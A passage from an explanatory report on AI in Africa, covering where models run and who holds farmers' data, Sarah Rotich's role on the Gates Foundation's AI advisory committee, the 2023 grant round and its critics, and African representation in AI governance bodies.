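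Someone must also pay to run the model, though a short question should cost less than the few cents per patient that Penda's clinics spent on AI Consult.

Her question travels from the mast overland towards the coast and, if the model runs abroad, through an undersea cable. National capacity is unlikely to be the problem. Techweez reported in June 2026 that Kenya's total internet capacity had reached 28,130 gigabits per second, or about half a megabit per second for each of its roughly 55 million people. At that rate, every Kenyan could ask a question at once and receive a 20-kilobyte answer in a third of a second. But the overland link from a remote mast may be much slower.

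The model probably runs outside Africa. In a July 2025 speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025), Kate Kallot, founder of the data company Amini, said Africa had 19 per cent of the world's people and less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity. She said the United States and China together had 90 per cent of the capacity and 21.6 per cent of the people. On those figures, they have at least 79 times as much capacity per person as Africa. Her 90 per cent figure seems too high for all data centres and may refer to specialised AI computing. Soy counts fewer than 250 data centres on the continent as of 2025, and the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Motolani Peltola* mentions an estimate of 700 more over the coming decade.

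Moving the model to Nairobi would hardly speed up the answer to the farmer. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels 10,000 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a second, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write its reply. A local data centre would matter more if a cable broke, or if Kenya wanted its courts and regulators to have power over the company that runs the model.

The Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality's *BRCK* says that BRCK's later router, the SupaBRCK, stored content locally, so users could open some material without fetching it from a distant server. Stored content can't answer every new question, but a more powerful computer in the village could run a small AI model and answer the farmer without any cable. Kallot favours smaller local models for similar reasons. The model would probably be less capable than those in large data centres, but the farmer's questions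 could stay in the village.

Otherwise the company that runs the model receives her question, the name of her crop and perhaps her location. Building the data centre in Kenya would not necessarily give Kenyans control over that information. Soy points out that a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data from technology companies wherever the companies store it. If an American company owned the Nairobi data centre, American authorities could demand the farmer's question.

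## How has she taken part in AI policy, and who speaks for Africa there?

Rotich has held one known policy post concerned with AI, a seat on the Gates Foundation's advisory committee. The foundation chose her and pays for the AI projects the committee was meant to advise on. Her three other policy posts dealt with technology, data and economic development.

Microsoft put her on the advisory council of 4Afrika, a programme it launched in 2013 to spread its technology and digital skills on the continent. The council could advise Microsoft, but the company decided what to spend. Ban Ki-moon appointed her to the UN data group of 2014–15, whose recommendations did not bind governments. She also sat on the board of Vision 2030, the Kenyan government's long-term development plan. The government appoints that board, which oversees the secretariat that tracks the plan's main projects. Ministries run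 the projects and hold the budgets. The Vision 2030 board is the only one of the four bodies to which an African state appointed her.

### A committee, not the foundation's board

Techweez's headline mistakenly put Rotich on the foundation's own board. The error is understandable, because the LinkedIn post it quoted from her called the committee the "AI and Ethics Board", and she had just resigned from a company board. Her resignation as a non-executive director of the Standard Group, which publishes The Standard, took effect on 18 September. The part of the company's notice that Techweez printed gives no reason.

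The Gates Foundation's trustees were to meet three times a year and approve its annual budget and four-year plan, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation brings on new four board members following divorce* (2022). In August 2022, Local 10 (2022) listed the trustees as Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates, chief executive Mark Suzman and five outsiders. One of the five was Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur, so at least one African had a vote on the budget.

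The committee had a much smaller job. Suzman wrote in *The first principles guiding our work with AI* that its outside experts would comment on the design of programmes, advise on guarding against bias, and "provide accountability within the organization and our grantees". "Accountability" is a strong word, since the committee had no stated power to block a grant or publish an objection. A member who thought a chatbot for pregnant women was unsafe could tell the staff, but they could apparently go ahead with it anyway.

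According to the Gates Foundation's staff profile *Zameer Brey*, Brey oversaw both the AI grants and the creation of the outside committee. The foundation has no known public list of the committee's members, so it is hard to check whether he recruited tough critics of his own programme.

The only other name found is Rachel Adams, the South African researcher who joined Rotich on the Dakar panel. She advises the committee, according to the University of Cape Town's *Dr Rachel Adams*, which may or may not mean she was a member. Her institute and the Indian group Digital Futures Lab advised the foundation's 2023 grantees on ethics, research methods and gender, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA to collaborate with Gates Foundation to strengthen AI research*.

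The committee's activities are unknown. No minutes or published advice are easy to find, and it may no longer exist. The latest known mention of it is in the Cape Town profile, which must date from before 2025 because it lists as forthcoming a book that Adams published that year.

Rotich's one public statement as a committee member, from August 2023, also closely resembles the foundation's own language. It begins almost word for word like a line in Suzman's essay, which said that earlier technologies "delivered uneven benefits in many parts of the world". His essay is probably older, since he wrote it while the foundation was still setting up the committee. Suzman mainly blamed a lack of access to new technology for the uneven benefits, whereas Rotich blamed discrimination, inequality and bias.

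### Who won the 2023 grants

Far more Africans took part through the foundation's grants than through its committee. The foundation invited proposals for projects using large language models on 22 May 2023 and closed the call on 5 June. It received more than 1,300 proposals, from nearly 50 countries according to Devex. GeekWire reported that the foundation raised its planned spending from $3 million to $5 million. It made 48 awards of up to $100,000 each, about one for every 27 proposals.

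Grand Challenges' notice of the awards, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Challenge Awards Announced* (2023), is dated 9 August. Rotich's statement probably came out the same day, although some copies of the release are dated 10 August.

The Gates Foundation stressed that the proposals arrived within two weeks and that more than 80 per cent came from low- and middle-income countries, but the terms of the call make both figures less impressive. Applicants had only two weeks, and the main document they had to write was at most two pages long. Grand Challenges' *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Rules & Guidelines* (2023) limited eligibility to organisations based in those countries, although they could have partners elsewhere, so it is surprising that the share wasn't closer to 100 per cent.

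ICTworks counted 29 African grants in the final selection: six in South Africa, five in Kenya, four in Nigeria, three each in Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda, two in Malawi, and one each in Mali, Rwanda and Senegal. *Africans Secured 60% Of the Gates Foundation's $5 Million Fund* (Kpilaakaa, 2023) gives the same African total, with 13 grants in Asia and six to "American" researchers, who were Brazilian. South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria received more than half of the African grants, and 44 of the continent's 54 countries received none.

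Some grant recipients with African addresses were not African organisations. One of the Kenyan grants went to the Kenyan arm of Dalberg, an international consultancy, for a chatbot to be tried first in Guinea. A South African grant went to a subsidiary of Dimagi, an American software company, for work in Malawi.

### What the grantees could decide

Applicants could choose which problem to work on. The foundation required them to use ChatGPT-4 or something equally capable, according to Grand Challenges' *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* (2023). RobotsMali planned to use ChatGPT-4 to write children's stories in Bambara, because Malian schools teach almost entirely in French, which most Malians do not understand. At Makerere University in Uganda, researchers planned to put 1,000 farming questions to ChatGPT in English and Luganda and compare its answers with those of agricultural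 experts. The foundation seems to have applied its rule loosely, since a University of Cape Town team won a grant to test children's reading with wav2vec, a speech-recognition program from Facebook that is not a large language model.

Foundation staff chaired or co-chaired the proposal review panels, which included some outside reviewers. An executive committee then made the final choice. The published rules mention no role for the AI advisory committee. Rotich probably didn't help choose the winners, because the awards are dated July and in August the foundation still described her as having "agreed to serve".

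The projects were to last up to three months, and the foundation expected the grantees to share their findings in Dakar that October. Three months is long enough to check whether a chatbot gives accurate answers, but too short to show that it makes many people healthier. A collected account of the results is hard to find. Grand Challenges' *All Awards* describes the grantees' plans, such as testing an AI tutor in ten Kenyan schools, but not their results.

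Penda Health was among the Kenyan winners, with a grant for a tool to help call-centre staff answer patients' messages. Penda's two large studies were of a different tool, AI Consult, so they are not results of this round.

At least one project seems to have outlasted its grant. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* reports that Your Choice, a South African chatbot that asks people about their sexual history to assess their risk of HIV, was in use in April 2025. That does not show how well the chatbot works.

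The wider Grand Challenges network then made more than fifty further grants, this time for 12 months. A later award went to the Armauer Hansen Research Institute in Ethiopia, which is to lead a group writing an ethics guide for AI developers in poorer countries, according to Grand Challenges' *Strengthening Ethics Capacity for Health AI Innovation*. That role gives an African institute more say than a grant to test someone else's model would, although developers can ignore the guide.

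### The critics and the foundation's answer

In *The Gates Foundation’s new AI initiative*, an editorial in *BMJ Global Health*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) attacked the 2023 round as another "magic bullet". They argued that the foundation habitually offers technical solutions to health inequalities that have historical and political causes. They accepted that new tools have often improved life for people who can obtain and control them, but expected language models to do far more harm than good if funders imposed them on health systems already fragile and fragmented. Faure works at the University of Cape Town, and her co-authors work at universities in the United States and Britain.

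More than a thousand organisations in poorer countries applied to the scheme, but this is weak evidence against calling it an "imposition". The applications show that organisations wanted grants, but tell us little about whether they would have spent the money on AI if they had been free to choose. A Malawian clinic that was short of nurses could ask for a chatbot in this round, but not for money to hire nurses.

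There is little evidence on harm. The later Penda trial showed no sign of the damage that the editorial predicted, but Shaffer and colleagues were worried about health systems much weaker than Penda's.

The call also raises a commercial concern because it named ChatGPT-4, a product of OpenAI, whose biggest backer at the time was Microsoft, the company Gates co-founded. The foundation has since become OpenAI's partner in Horizon 1000, which aims to reach its 1,000 clinics by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Suzman answers that all the foundation's grants are on the public record and that it follows a conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders can see from those records where the money went, but not why the foundation preferred one supplier.

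Suzman had already acknowledged some of the problems the critics raised. He wrote that marginalised communities had no "seat at the table" when developers built the models, and that careless use could reinforce bias and spread misinformation. He promised to treat low-income countries as partners in design, and to start with a few uses and expand as evidence accumulated.

In February 2026 the foundation joined the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome in a $60 million programme, 12 times the size of the 2023 round, to gather that evidence by evaluating AI health tools. Only four of 86 randomised trials of such tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). The African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi and J-PAL, an international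 network of researchers who run trials of social programmes, coordinate the applications and reviews. Local researchers co-lead the studies, and all the findings are to be open to everyone.

This could give African researchers more influence than a seat on an advisory committee would. If a Kenyan team shows that a tool does not help patients, the health ministry has a reason not to buy it. But the funders still chose what to study first, which was tools that help front-line health workers with tasks such as diagnosis and referral. In *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, Bain and Njei (2025) listed unequal power and agenda-setting among the long-standing concerns about global health research. Bain works at the Nairobi centre that now helps to run the programme. Wellcome has supported both sides of the argument, since the editorial by Shaffer and colleagues also lists Wellcome funding.

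### Representation through governments

African governments have their own routes into AI policy, and Rotich has no known part in any of them. Unlike a foundation, which can refuse to fund a harmful product, a state can ban it or fine its maker. The African Union approved a continental AI strategy in July 2024. According to *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026), the strategy makes countries responsible for dealing with biased systems, human rights violations and breaches of data security, and calls for independent institutions that can enforce the rules.

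Those independent institutions did not yet exist when Tombe and Kilungu wrote in May 2026. Kenya had an AI task force and Zambia had a national council, but both were government bodies with limited oversight powers.

Governments may also represent their own citizens poorly. During Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, activists built a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. Networks of pro-government accounts spread AI-generated pictures of protesters with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Protesters affected by the shutdown would have had little reason to want the same government to speak for them on AI.

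At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders announced a declaration proposing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an African scientific panel. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and campaigners, also expected an African AI council to follow. As proposed, the fund would be a thousand times the size of the Gates-backed evaluation programme and would let Africans decide which data centres and models to build. But the declaration doesn't provide the money, and whoever does will probably want a say in how it is spent.

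The same few people appear in both settings. In Kigali, Cassava, which Masiyiwa founded, presented plans for more computing capacity in Africa. Adams, who advised the Gates committee, was also a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*. A funder's adviser can therefore also help write policy for governments, though Rotich is not known to have done so.

Eight of the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI are African. This fifth is close to Africa's share of the world's population. The General Assembly, where every country has one vote, appoints the members. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but cannot set rules. Governments discuss the findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also cannot set binding rules.

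Africans can also struggle to attend. In *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?*, Muriithi described the 2026 dialogue in Geneva. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, complained there that Africans face some of the world's highest visa refusal rates when they try to attend such meetings. Muriithi, a Kenyan, attended because Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva, had picked her as one of 15 fellows.
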